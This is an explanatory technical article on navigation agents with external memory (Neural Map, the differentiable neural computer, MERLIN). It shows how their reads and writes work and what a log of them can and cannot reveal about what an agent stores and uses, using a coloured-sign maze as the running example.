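# Inspecting the reads and writes of navigation agents with external memory

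## External memory in navigation agents and what inspection can show

An external memory is a store of vectors (lists of numbers) separate from the neural network that does the computing. The network writes vectors to the store with one explicit operation and reads them with another. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have attached such stores to agents that learn by trial and error to navigate mazes and virtual buildings. Designs include Neural Map, the differentiable neural computer (DNC) and MERLIN. The older approach is long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that keeps information about the past in a fixed-size block of numbers and updates it at every step.

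External memory is attractive for understanding navigation agents because its reads and writes have addresses. An observer can log what the agent wrote, where it was at the time, and when it read that entry back. The question is whether such a log gives people usable records of places and events, and whether it does so more readily than the numbers inside an LSTM.

### A maze with a coloured sign

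These agents need memory because of partial observability, which means that the current observation leaves out information the agent needs to choose well. Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* gives the example of two positions in a maze that look identical, although the same action leads to different results in each. In principle, the best action then depends on the whole history of observations and actions, which is usually too much to process exactly. In the formulation in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead learns to summarise the history in a memory state and acts on that summary.

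A good example is the Goal-Search maze in *Neural Map* (Parisotto and Salakhutdinov, 2017). The agent starts at the top of a randomly generated maze, near a coloured sign. The maze contains two goals, one teal and one red. If the sign is blue, the teal goal gives a reward and the red one gives a penalty; if the sign is green, the reverse is true. The agent sees only a narrow strip, fifteen squares ahead and one to either side, and walls block its view. The sign soon drops out of sight, so when a goal comes into view, perhaps dozens of steps later, the agent must remember the sign's colour to know whether to enter it.

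Parisotto and Salakhutdinov adapted this maze from a simpler one in *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (Oh, Chockalingam and colleagues, 2016), which had the sign at one end of a corridor and the two goals at the other. As Oh and colleagues point out, the sign's colour matters only at the far end. One of their agents had no memory beyond the last twelve frames of video. It reached the correct goal about 99% of the time on the corridors it had trained on, which were five to nine blocks long. On corridors of fifteen blocks or more, where the sign fell outside that window, it succeeded in roughly half of the episodes, no better than chance.

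### Where the colour goes

An LSTM carries the colour in its state, which is two fixed-length vectors, the hidden vector and the cell vector. According to Bakker, each number in the cell vector can persist without fading, and learned gates regulate access to it. An input gate controls how much new information enters, an output gate controls how much reaches the rest of the network, and a forget gate can reset the number once it is no longer useful. In the maze, a trained LSTM could open the input gate at the sign to store the colour, keep that gate closed along the corridors, and open the output gate when a goal appears.

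This works. Bakker tested it in a T-shaped maze where a "road sign" at the start indicates whether to turn north or south at the junction, and every position in the corridor between looks the same. A network with just three of these gated memory units learned the task in all ten training runs for corridors of up to 50 steps. Shchendrigin and colleagues, a generation of architectures later, got perfect scores from an LSTM agent on the same kind of maze. They also chained up to ten corridors together, each with a fresh sign that cancels the one before, and there the LSTM coped better than a transformer and two newer structured memories. (On a different task, remembering the colour of a single cube on a grid, the LSTM managed only 52% and the other three were perfect, so the ranking depends on the task.)

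The LSTM can hold the sign, but an observer will have difficulty finding it in the network's state. The LSTM agent that Parisotto and Salakhutdinov trained for comparison had 128 units, so printing its state at the moment of decision gives two lists of 128 numbers. Those lists hold the colour along with whatever else the agent is carrying, such as recent turns, corridors already tried, or a goal it passed earlier. Any of the numbers may change at any step, and none is labelled with when it took its value or where the agent was standing. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the DNC, makes the general point that ordinary neural networks mix computation and memory, whereas a conventional computer separates them.

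Their solution was to separate them in the neural network too. The external memory is a table in which each row holds one vector. (If the designer lays the memory out as a map, each cell serves as a row.) The network that operates the table is called the controller. Graves and colleagues compare the controller to a computer's processor and the table to its RAM. A write puts a vector from the controller in a row or changes the vector already there.

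To read in the usual scheme, the controller produces another vector, the query, which the system compares with every row. Each row receives a weight, with better matches getting larger weights. These weights, together called the read weighting, are never negative and sum to one. The controller then receives the weighted average of all the rows.

Suppose the agent passes a green sign at step 3, and the controller writes a vector into row 3. Forty steps later, the red goal comes into view. The controller issues a query, and row 3 matches best and gets a weight of 0.9, while the other rows share the remaining 0.1. The returned vector is therefore mostly row 3, and the controller combines it with the current view to pick an action. The observer has been keeping a write log, which records when the controller wrote each row and where the agent stood. Looking up row 3 in the log shows that the controller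 wrote it at step 3, beside the sign, and an LSTM allows no comparable lookup.

The numbers in that example make the read easy to interpret. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), which describes the DNC's predecessor, notes that a read can focus sharply on a single location or weakly on many. If the weight is spread evenly over forty rows, the log links the read equally to forty moments.

### Records of places and records of moments

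*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) points out that the definition of memory varies between studies, and distinguishes memory of past observations within one environment from the reuse of skills across tasks. The coloured sign requires memory of past observations, which two kinds of record could provide.

A spatial record is stored information about what is where, such as "there is a green sign at the top of the maze", that an observer can tie to positions in the environment. An episodic record is stored information about a particular past moment, such as "at step 3 the agent saw a green sign", that an observer can tie to the time of writing. The term "episodic" comes from psychology. *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) recounts that in 1972 Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which stores specific events and their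 context, from semantic memory, a structured store of general knowledge.

A record of a place differs from a record of a moment once the agent retraces its steps in the maze. If the memory has one cell per location and each visit overwrites the last, the cell for the start still describes that place when the agent returns, but the vector from the earlier visit is gone. If the memory instead adds a new row at every step, ten passes through one doorway leave ten rows. Each row belongs to a specific moment, so an observer who wants to know about the doorway has to find all ten and combine them.

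The write log alone does not make a row a record of either sort, because every row was written at some time and with the agent at some location. The row is a record of the sign only if its vector carries information about the sign.

### Three meanings of "interpretable memory"

People who call a memory interpretable may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence:

- Address: an observer can see which row or cell the agent used.
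- Content: an observer can tell what is stored there.
- Use: the agent's behaviour depends on it.

When an external memory uses a query and a read weighting, establishing the address claim takes little extra work, because the program already computes the weighting and the observer only has to save it. The other two claims do not follow from the address claim. In the earlier example, the log shows a weight of 0.9 on the row from beside the sign when the red goal appears, but this does not by itself show that the agent has just recalled the colour.

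But the row is a list of numbers, and those numbers might describe the shape of the first corridor. Or they might record that a sign was there but not its colour, which would be enough to match a query for "sign" but not to help the agent choose a goal. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced MERLIN, gives reason to take these possibilities seriously. Wayne and colleagues compared MERLIN with agents that learned what to store from reward alone, and found that those agents were less able to learn to write essential information into memory. One of them had an external memory and wrote a new row at every step, so its log would have looked orderly despite this weakness. Wayne and colleagues conclude that a large memory is not enough unless the right information is stored in it in the right format.

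Now suppose that row 3 does hold "green". The controller is often an LSTM, which also processed the sign and may have kept the colour in its own state since then. In that case, the later layers give almost no weight to the vector read from row 3, and the agent walks to the same goal even if the row is erased.

Some trained networks have made almost no use of their external memory, though the clearest case comes from question answering rather than mazes. The DNC's output is the sum of one part from the controller and one from the memory, so removing the controller's part shows how well the memory does alone. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (2018) reports this test and finds that, in training runs that failed to converge, the memory had almost no influence on finding the right answer. It suggests that the direct route from controller to output brings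 quick early success, so the network learns to rely on the controller exclusively. *The Kanerva Machine* (2018) guards against this problem to make a fair comparison with the DNC. It removes the direct route and replaces the usual LSTM controller with a network that has no recurrent state, so that the controller cannot serve as a second memory.

Even in a network with no external memory, the information that can be read from internal vectors may also differ from the information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. The experimenters trained small models, called probes, to recover the count from internal vectors. Separately, they swapped vectors in to see whether the answer changed. In the final layer, the probes recovered the count very well from the vectors for the objects, but swapping those vectors no longer affected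 the answer. In the middle layers, swapping changed the answer even though the probes recovered little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise says of probes in general that later layers may never use the property a probe detects.

Recent work on agents does not always distinguish evidence about a memory's addresses and content from evidence that the agent uses the memory. *ELMUR* (2025) tests an agent with external memory on a task where it must remember one of three colours. The writes rotate cleanly through three slots, which is good evidence on addresses. Probes recover the colour from the first layer's memory right after the agent has seen it, which is good evidence on content. *ELMUR* then concludes that the agent performs better because it makes functional use of the memory. That may well be true, but neither a probe nor a pattern of writes can establish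 it.

External memory has a built-in advantage over an LSTM in showing where an agent reads and writes, because an LSTM state has no addresses. It has no such built-in advantage in showing what the agent stores or how the agent uses it, because an observer can train a decoder on an LSTM state, or alter that state mid-run, just as well as with a memory row.

### Explaining a wrong turn

This matters most when an agent passes a blue sign but walks to the red goal and takes the penalty, and someone has to find out why. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) points out that an agent's total reward does not separate the performance of its memory from that of its policy, or show what the memory has learned. The agent may never have stored the colour. It may have stored the colour but matched the query to a different row, or retrieved it correctly while the controller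 did not use it. Or the memory may have worked throughout, and the agent steers badly. Each fault needs a different repair, but all of them can produce the same wrong turn.

Oh and colleagues' LSTM agent chose correctly about 98% of the time in the corridors it had trained on, but only 60.5% of the time in corridors thirty blocks long. They could only conjecture that the long gap between sign and goals made the colour hard to retain. For their agents with an external memory, which simply held recent frames, they could look at the read weightings. The best of these agents focused sharply on the frame with the sign, and only on reaching the end of the corridor. The other two showed a similar but blurrier focus, and they visited wrong goals more often in large mazes. This is a far better lead than anything the LSTM agent provided, but it is still a correlation between agents that also differ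 in how they form their queries. It leaves open whether a sharper read would have prevented any particular wrong turn.

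## How Neural Map, the differentiable neural computer and MERLIN write and read

The coloured-sign example assumed that row 3 was written at a single time and place, which an observer could look up. Whether this is true of a row depends on the addressing scheme, which determines the rows or cells that a write changes and a read uses. Neural Map always writes to the cell that corresponds to the agent's current position. The DNC learns where to write and may spread one write over several rows. MERLIN writes to a new row at every step.

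The designer fixes part of each scheme before training, and an observer needs to know which part. For example, Neural Map's write locations trace the agent's path, so a plot of them would look just as tidy for an agent that had learned nothing.

### Neural Map: a cell for each place

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov's Neural Map arranges its memory as a grid. In their two-dimensional mazes, the grid has 15 by 15 cells, each holding a vector of 32 numbers. The environment supplies the agent's coordinates, and a fixed rescaling turns them into a cell address (xₜ, yₜ), where t is the time step. The vector sₜ represents the agent's current view. At each step, the agent reads the map in two ways and then writes to it.

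The global read passes the whole map through a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the grid and condenses the results:

rₜ = CNN(Mₜ)

Mₜ is the map at step t, and rₜ is a single vector of 32 numbers that summarises it. The context read uses a query and a read weighting:

qₜ = A(sₜ, rₜ)

αₜ(x, y) = exp(qₜ · Mₜ(x, y)) / Σ exp(qₜ · Mₜ(x′, y′))

cₜ = Σ αₜ(x, y) Mₜ(x, y)

A is a learned matrix that turns the view and the summary into the query qₜ. Mₜ(x, y) is the vector in one cell, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. exp(a) means e to the power a. The sum in the denominator runs over every cell. This way of turning scores into weights is called a softmax. The weights αₜ are the read weighting, and the read returns the vector cₜ.

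The write then changes one cell:

n = F(sₜ, rₜ, cₜ, Mₜ(xₜ, yₜ))

Mₜ₊₁(xₜ, yₜ) = n, while every other cell keeps its vector.

F is a learned network, and its inputs include the old vector in the agent's cell. In this plain version n replaces the old vector outright. A second version borrows its update from the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM:

n = (1 − g) ⊙ Mₜ(xₜ, yₜ) + g ⊙ m

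Here m is a candidate vector, ⊙ multiplies vectors element by element, and g is a learned gate with a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the cell. Another gate controls how much the old vector contributes to m. If g stays at 0.1 for some number, one write keeps 90% of the old value and ten writes keep about 35%. The agent writes at every step, even when it only turns on the spot, so a single visit to a cell can quickly produce many writes.

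A cell's address is where the agent stood when it wrote, which may differ from the location of what it saw. An agent in these mazes sees up to fifteen squares ahead, so it could store a sign's colour in a cell far down the corridor from the sign.

At each step, an observer should log the agent's coordinates, the cell's vector before and after the write, the gate g, the query and the full grid of weights αₜ. The designer fixed the grid's size, the rescaling, and the rule that the agent writes once per step, at its own position. Training determined the content of the cells and the queries.

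A plot of the weights αₜ shows only part of what the agent reads. The network that picks the action receives rₜ, cₜ and the newly written vector n. The global read has no weighting, so a cell with a context weight of zero can still affect the action through rₜ. It can also affect the query and the next write, because both take rₜ as input. Saved values of rₜ show that the summary changed but not which cell changed it.

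A cell of zeros still receives some weight, because its inner product with any query is 0 and exp(0) is 1. If 224 of the 225 cells hold zeros, the remaining cell needs an inner product of about 7.6 to get 90% of the weight. A pale, even heat map early in an episode may therefore mean only that most of the memory is still empty. The inner product also grows with the length of the stored vector, so a cell can get a large weight because its numbers are large, even if its direction doesn't match the query's especially well.

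Parisotto and Salakhutdinov describe a variant that makes the context read easier to interpret. It splits each cell into a key half, which the agent compares with the query, and a value half, which the read returns. An observer can then examine what the agent matches on separately from what it retrieves.

#### When the position is coarse or missing

In a three-dimensional version built on the video game Doom, the map had only 9 by 9 cells, so several positions in the maze shared a cell. Agents with the map alone often got stuck at walls, starting to turn one way and then the other, because the map did not preserve which way they had begun to turn. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov fixed this by adding an LSTM to keep track of recent actions, but this also gave the agent a second memory outside the map. A log for this agent needs the raw coordinates and the LSTM state as well as the cell.

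The larger drawback of the design is that it has to be given the agent's position. As an alternative, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov propose an egocentric map, which needs only the agent's velocity. The agent always writes to the centre cell, and whenever it moves, the whole map shifts the other way. A cell address then gives a position relative to the agent, such as three cells behind it, so an observer has to add up all the shifts to work out which place in the maze the cell represents. Anything that shifts past the edge is lost, and zeros come in on the other side. On a 15 by 15 map the edge is seven cells from the centre, so an agent that walked eight cells from where it saw the sign would lose what it had written there, even if it later came back.

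### The DNC: finding a row by its content

The DNC's memory is a list of N rows, each a vector of W numbers, and nothing in its addressing refers to the environment. At every step, the controller outputs the values that control the reads and the write. With four read heads and rows of 64 numbers, there are 471 of these values, and an observer can save all of them.

The basic mechanism is content-based addressing, with a sharpness β:

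c(i) = exp(β cos(q, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β cos(q, M(j)))

M(i) is the vector in row i, and c(i) is the weight on it. The cosine similarity, cos, is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The controller emits a new q and β for each lookup, and in the DNC β is at least 1.

Suppose the agent has passed a green sign and now sees the red goal, and its memory has three rows. It wrote row 3 beside the sign, row 4 one step later with the sign still in view, and row 30 in a distant corridor. The query's similarities to these rows are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, respectively.

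At β = 1 the exponentials are e^0.9 = 2.46, e^0.7 = 2.01 and e^0.1 = 1.11, which add up to 5.58. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. The returned vector is a blend, and a fifth of it comes from a corridor unrelated to the sign.

At β = 20 the exponents are 18, 14 and 2. The exponential for row 3 is now e⁴, or about 55, times the one for row 4, and the exponential for row 30 is negligible. The weights are 0.98, 0.02 and practically 0, so the read returns row 3 almost unchanged.

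The query matched the rows equally well both times, and only β differed. An observer who saves the weights without β and the similarities cannot tell whether a diffuse read came from a poor match or a low β. Focusing is also harder in a memory with more than three rows. If a memory has 1,350 rows and the best row's similarity is 0.2 higher than that of every other row, β must be about 47 to give that row 90% of the weight.

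The cosine also uses the whole row. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness*, point out that the score therefore depends partly on the content to be retrieved, which cannot be put in the query. Suppose one number in a row is a tag meaning "sign", with value 1, and the query specifies only that tag. If the rest of the row has length 1, the similarity is 1/√2, or 0.71. If the rest has length 3, the similarity falls to 1/√10, or 0.32, although the tag is the same. To address this, Csordás and Schmidhuber have the controller emit a mask that hides part of the query and the rows during the comparison. In an ordinary DNC, a low weight on a row does not show that the row lacks the content specified in the query.

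### The DNC: where a write goes

Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, describe writing as a series of choices. The controller can write or not, and if it writes, it can use a fresh location or update one that already holds the information it is searching for. In the equations each choice is a number between 0 and 1, so a single step can do some of each:

v = gʷ (gᵃ a + (1 − gᵃ) c)

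The write weighting v sets how strongly a write affects each memory row. The write gate gʷ scales the whole write. The allocation gate gᵃ divides the write between a, which favours unused rows, and c, which comes from a content lookup with its own query.

The allocation weighting a depends on a usage value u(i) between 0 and 1 for every row:

ψₜ(i) = Πₕ (1 − φₕ wₕ,ₜ₋₁(i))

uₜ(i) = (uₜ₋₁(i) + vₜ₋₁(i) − uₜ₋₁(i) vₜ₋₁(i)) ψₜ(i)

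Writing to a row raises its usage. The product Πₕ runs over the read heads, wₕ,ₜ₋₁(i) is the weight head h put on row i at the previous step, and φₕ is a free gate from the controller. If a head has just read a row and that head's free gate is near 1, ψ is near 0 and the row becomes available again. If the free gates stay near 0, the agent can read the row many times without releasing it.

The DNC then sorts the rows from least to most used. Each row gets a weight of 1 − u(i), multiplied by the usages of all the rows ahead of it in the sorted list. Pérez-Ortiz (2017), in *A bit-by-bit guide to the equations governing differentiable neural computers*, gives an example with four rows whose usages are 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5. Their allocation weights are 0.12, 0.016, 0.8 and 0.04. Row 3 has the lowest usage and gets most of the allocation, but every row gets some. The whole allocation goes to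 a single row only if some row has a usage of exactly 0.

Finally, the write changes the rows:

Mₜ(i) = Mₜ₋₁(i) ⊙ (1 − v(i) e) + v(i) d

The vector d is the new content, and the erase vector e, with values from 0 to 1, sets how much of each number in the row to clear first. If every value in e is 1 and v(i) is 0.8, the row keeps 20% of its old vector and gains 80% of d.

A log that records one time and place per row doesn't work for the DNC, because a row may contain parts of several writes made in different places. The log instead needs a list of contributions for each row. An observer can keep this list by multiplying the earlier shares by 1 − v(i)e at every write and adding a new entry of size v(i). If the erase vector is uneven, the shares differ from number to number within the row. When the weightings are sharp, the list shrinks to almost one entry, and the row can be assigned a single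 time and place. The sharpness of the weightings needs to be checked for each trained network.

Freeing a row creates a different problem. The free gates lower its usage but leave its vector in place, where content lookup can still find it. Csordás and Schmidhuber saw the likely effect in a task that required a DNC to repeat many short sequences in turn. The network has to find the start of the current sequence, but the freed row marking the start of an earlier one may match the query just as well. The ordinary DNC failed as the number of sequences grew, while a version that wiped freed rows and kept the write order sharper solved the task. Even with access to every weighting, they could not confirm that leftover rows were the cause, because "neither the write vector nor the look-up key is easily human-interpretable". Since a freed row's vector can still be read, an observer should keep the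 row's history in the log until a later write replaces the vector, even if usage falls to zero before then.

### The temporal link matrix

Content lookup cannot answer the request "what did I write next?", which an agent needs if it is to replay a route or a list of instructions in order. The DNC keeps a separate N by N table for this, the temporal link matrix L. Its entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if row i was the next row written after row j. Two updates maintain it:

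pₜ(i) = (1 − Σⱼ vₜ(j)) pₜ₋₁(i) + vₜ(i)

Lₜ(i, j) = (1 − vₜ(i) − vₜ(j)) Lₜ₋₁(i, j) + vₜ(i) pₜ₋₁(j)

The precedence weighting p measures the degree to which each row was the last one written. If nothing is written for ten steps, v stays near zero and p keeps its value, so the next write is still linked to the row written before the gap. The second line weakens old links to and from any row that the current write changes, then adds a link from the previously written row. Diagonal entries stay at 0 because a row cannot follow itself.

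Pérez-Ortiz gives an example with writes to row 2, then row 4, then row 1. The matrix has L(4, 2) = 1 and L(1, 4) = 1, and zeros elsewhere. If a head has just read row 4, multiplying L by its read weighting moves the focus forward to row 1. Multiplying by the transpose of L, with rows and columns swapped, moves it back to row 2. Each read head then mixes the three options:

wₜ = π₁ bₜ + π₂ cₜ + π₃ fₜ

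where bₜ is the backward weighting, cₜ the content weighting and fₜ the forward weighting. The three read modes π₁, π₂ and π₃ come from the controller and sum to one.

An observer should log the read modes because they change what a high weight means. If π₃ is near 1, the head is on row 1 because that row was written after row 4, and the query played no part. Graves and colleagues show such a log for a DNC that follows a route on the London Underground map. One head used content lookup to find the stations. The other moved forward through the links to fetch the instructions in order, so its queries would not explain its reads.

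The links blur when writes spread their weight over several rows. If every write puts 0.8 of its weight on the intended row and scatters the rest, the link between two successive rows is at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and following three successive links leaves about 0.26 of the weight on the correct row. Csordás and Schmidhuber found this blurring in a trained network, and its read modes showed that it had largely stopped using the links and relied on content lookup. When they added a step that sharpens the forward and backward weightings, the network used the links again.

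L is worth saving because the network uses it, including its errors, to read from memory. An observer who has recorded the step of every write doesn't need L to reconstruct their order.

So the designer of a DNC fixes the number and length of the rows, the number of heads and the mechanisms for lookup, allocation and linking. Through training, the network learns whether, where and what to write, and which mechanism to use to read it back. Researchers can therefore learn a lot from a log of its reads and writes. The links are computationally demanding, since with 1,350 rows the link matrix has over 1.8 million entries. Graves and colleagues describe a less demanding approximation that keeps about eight links per row. Wayne and colleagues used the exact version, and because of the computation it required, they tried a DNC agent only on a short card-matching game.

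### MERLIN: a new row at every step

Wayne and colleagues simplified the DNC for MERLIN's memory by dropping the link matrix, the erase vector and the learned choice of where to write. At step t the agent writes to row t. While unused rows remain, the row number is therefore also the time step, and one line of code can look up where the agent stood when it wrote a given row.

The agent's memory-based predictor compresses each observation into a vector zₜ, called the state variable, and stores it in memory. A separate policy chooses the actions and can read the memory but not write to it. In the navigation tasks, zₜ has 200 numbers, while the camera image alone has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288.

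Both parts read by the cosine formula with sharpness β, much as in the DNC's content lookup. (Here β can be any positive number, so reads can be even flatter than the DNC allows.) The predictor has three read heads, and the policy has one, each with its own query and β. At each step things happen in this order:

1. The predictor forms zₜ from the new observation, its LSTM state and what its heads read at the previous step.
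2. The policy receives zₜ, reads the memory once and picks an action.
3. The predictor takes in zₜ and the action, and its three heads read the memory.
4. The agent writes zₜ into row t.

In MERLIN, the predictor reads from memory after the action at step t, so those reads cannot have influenced that action. They can affect the next action, but only through the next state variable, because the policy never receives them directly. A log should therefore record the four heads separately and note whether each read came before or after the action. Unlike MERLIN, the DNC writes before it reads, so a head can read a row that the controller has just changed. Such a read is little evidence that the agent is recalling the past.

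Blank rows may also receive weight. The memory starts as all zeros, and the cosine similarity with a zero vector is zero divided by zero. Csordás and Schmidhuber note that working code usually adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the similarity 0. If MERLIN's code does the same, blank rows receive weight just as empty cells do in Neural Map. Suppose that 100 of 1,350 rows are full and each has a similarity of 0.9 with the query. At β = 1, the blank rows would get about 84% of the weight, but at β = 20 they would get almost none. Because blank rows contain only zeros, they shrink the returned vector without changing its direction, but any average over row numbers or places will be wrong unless the observer leaves them out.

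### The retroactive half of each row

A MERLIN row in the navigation tasks has 400 numbers, twice as many as zₜ. The first half is the state variable from the moment of writing. The second half starts blank and fills up afterwards, a process that Wayne and colleagues call retroactive memory updating. At every later step t, the agent adds the new state variable to the second half of each earlier row k, with a weight that falls with distance:

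second half of row k ← second half of row k + (1 − γ) γᵗ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ zₜ

The discount γ is 0.96 in navigation, so the state variable one step later enters with weight 0.04, the next with 0.0384, and so on. Over a long stretch the weights add up to one, and their average distance is 1/(1 − γ) = 25 steps. At 15 steps a second that is about 1.7 seconds. It is a sliding average without a sharp edge: half the weight falls on the first 17 steps, 64% on the first 25, and the rest trails off behind. (The formula in the main text of the paper multiplies every weight by another 0.96, which makes no practical difference.)

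Wayne and colleagues added it so that a row written at a landmark can also carry information about a goal the agent found shortly afterwards. When the agent sees the landmark again, one read returns both. Queries are also 400 numbers long, so the agent can find a row by what happened after it was written as well as by what the agent saw at the time.

This makes a row harder to date exactly. The first half dates from step k, but the second half describes where the agent went next and keeps changing. Ten steps after the write, the second half has received only a third of its eventual weight. An observer who wants to know what a read returned must save the row as it stood at the time of the read, because the second half is still empty when the row is first written.

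The second half of a row can even describe a different part of the maze. In the navigation tasks, the agent jumps to a random starting point each time it reaches the goal, and nothing in the published update rule stops the averaging when it jumps. If a row is written five steps before the goal, 0.96⁵, or about 82%, of the weight in its completed second half comes from steps after the jump. The write log would correctly place that row near the goal, although most of its second half consists of state variables from elsewhere in the maze.

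### What training puts in the rows

The addresses in MERLIN are fixed, so what the agent learns about writing is all in the content of zₜ. Wayne and colleagues train the predictor to make good predictions, and not directly to earn reward. Before an observation arrives, the predictor issues a probability distribution over the next state variable, called the prior, using its LSTM state and what it has read from memory. Once the observation is in, it issues a corrected distribution, the posterior, and draws zₜ at random from that. Training then maximises, averaged over such draws,

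Σₜ ( log p(oₜ, Rₜ | zₜ) − KL(posteriorₜ ‖ priorₜ) )

Here oₜ is the observation, and Rₜ is the return, the discounted sum of future rewards. The first term is large when small networks called decoders can predict the return and can rebuild the image, the agent's velocity, its last action and reward, and any text instruction from zₜ alone. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior and is small when the observation was unsurprising.

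Because of the first term, a row must hold enough information to reconstruct what the agent saw, whether or not it was useful at the time. The return prediction encourages zₜ to encode what matters for reward. For example, a small sign takes up few pixels, so reconstructing the image may give only a weak incentive to keep its colour, which predicting the return can strengthen. The second term trains the memory reads, because better recall improves the prior. The predictor's three heads therefore learn to fetch what helps predict the next observation, so a sharp read by one of them does not by itself show that the agent needs that row to choose an action.

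The policy learns from reward, but its training signal stops before the predictor, so reward cannot change zₜ through the policy. Wayne and colleagues blocked the signal to show that the memory could work without it, and removing the block made no obvious difference to performance.

RL-MEM, the agent MERLIN is compared with, also has an external memory but learns from reward alone. It has no predictor or decoders, and its memory rows have no retroactive half. It uses the same image encoder as MERLIN and also reads by cosine similarity, with three read heads. At every step, its LSTM controller produces a vector of 200 numbers and writes it to the next memory row.

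Learning from reward is hard across a long gap. Training adjusts the network over windows of 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, so if RL-MEM passes the sign at step 3 and chooses a goal at step 43, the training signal from that choice cannot reach the write at step 3. In MERLIN, the training signal for the sign arises at step 3, when the decoders try to rebuild the image. This makes RL-MEM a useful control for inspecting memories. Its log has the same form as MERLIN's, with a step and a place for every row, so any difference in how informative the rows are must come from how the agents learned to fill them and from the retroactive half.

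The later Reconstructive Memory Agent, described in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), keeps most of this scheme. It is a simplified version of an earlier published agent and makes three reads per step, with the same softmax over similarities scaled by β. Each vector it reads is only as long as the state representation, so its rows have no room for a retroactive half and are easier to date than MERLIN's.

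### When the rows run out

MERLIN's memory has 1,350 rows in the navigation tasks, one for each step of an episode, so no row needs to be written twice. The simulator runs at 60 frames a second and the agent sees every fourth frame, which makes 15 steps a second, or 1,350 steps in a 90-second episode.

In the longest task that Wayne and colleagues set, the agent has to remember hidden platforms in three pools. Episodes last 360 seconds, or 5,400 steps. The first 1,350 writes fill the memory, and each of the other 4,050 must overwrite a row, so each row is overwritten three times on average. The row number therefore no longer gives the time, and the log must include the step of the latest write to each row.

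The choice of row also becomes informative, because MERLIN overwrites the row that has received the least total weight from the read heads so far. This favours moments that the agent has often recalled, as well as older rows, which have had longer to build up a total. A row that the agent has just overwritten is still at or near the bottom of the ranking and will be among the next to go unless a head soon reads it. The rows that remain at the end of such an episode are therefore not a fair sample of the agent's past, and a missing moment may have been in the memory for only a few steps. Preserving the full history requires copying each row before it is overwritten.

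### What each design lets an observer log

| Design | Designer fixes | Training determines | Observer can log | Main trap for the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Map | Grid size; one write per step, to the agent's cell | Cell contents, gates, queries, global read | Position, cell before and after each write, gates, context weights, global read vector | The global read has no weights, so cells can matter without showing up in the context read |
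| DNC | Number and length of rows; lookup, allocation and link rules | Whether, where and what to write; queries; read modes | Write and read weightings, erase and write vectors, β, usage, gates, links, read modes | One row can mix several writes, and freed rows keep their old vectors |
| MERLIN | Row t at step t; least-read row once the memory is full; retroactive average | State variables, queries, β | Step and place of each write, four separate read weightings, β, row contents at each read | The second half of a row describes later steps, and row numbers stop giving the time after 1,350 steps |
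| RL-MEM | A new row at every step; no retroactive half | Written vectors, queries and β, from reward alone | Step and place of each write, three read weightings, β, row contents | An orderly log can hide rows with little useful content |

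## Reading a memory laid out as a map

When the cells of a memory stand for places, an observer can plot the log on a floor plan to show where the read weighting falls at each step and how the cells' contents differ from place to place. Researchers have published such pictures for Neural Map and several later agents. But a picture of one read leaves out the policy's other inputs, which matter a great deal in at least one agent.

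### Drawing the reads and colouring the cells

The drawing needs the log and a floor plan, which the simulator can supply. For each step of an episode:

1. Draw the floor plan and mark the agent's position, its heading and the area it can see.
2. Convert each cell's address to a place. For Neural Map this means undoing the rescaling, while an egocentric map has to be shifted (and perhaps rotated) back into the world's coordinates.
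3. Shade each place by its read weight.
4. On a second copy of the plan, colour each cell that the agent has written to by its contents.
5. Put the agent's camera view alongside, and note the steps at which a sign, goal or other relevant object enters or leaves it.

The shading needs one fixed scale for the whole episode. On a 15 by 15 map, an even read gives each cell a weight of about 0.004. If the software scales each picture to its own maximum, a cell with a weight of 0.01 can look as bright as a cell that holds most of the weight in another picture.

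To colour the cells, the observer has to reduce each stored vector to three numbers, for red, green and blue. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the stored vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most, and so on. Each vector's coordinates along the first three directions set its colour. The observer should fit these directions once, on cells from many episodes, because fitting them separately for each episode would give the same contents different colours.

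Cells with similar colours have similar vectors, at least along those three directions. However, the directions with the most variation may have little to do with the task. Suppose one number in a cell is +1 if the agent saw a blue sign there, −1 if it saw a green one, and 0 in the other 224 cells. Its variance across all cells in many episodes is 1/225, or about 0.004. A number that is +1 or −1 in every cell, depending on whether a wall was ahead, has a variance of 1. The colouring would show the walls and could miss the sign. To find the sign's colour, it is better to fit the components to the sign's cell alone, taken from many episodes.

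### Neural Map in the coloured-sign maze

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov trained each agent for 160 million steps on random mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares. They tested it on 1,000 held-out mazes, 572 small (up to 11 by 11) and 428 large. The agent had 500 steps to find the correct goal. An agent that always reached a goal but ignored the sign would solve about half the mazes.

In the first version of the paper, from 2017, the gated Neural Map solved 96.4% of the held-out mazes and the LSTM solved only 57.4%. In the version Parisotto and Salakhutdinov presented at a conference in 2018, the Neural Map scores were the same, but the LSTM solved 91.4%.

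| Agent | All held-out mazes, 2017 | All held-out mazes, 2018 | Large mazes only, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 57.4% | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Memory of the last 32 observations | 83.4% | 87.4% | 74.6% |
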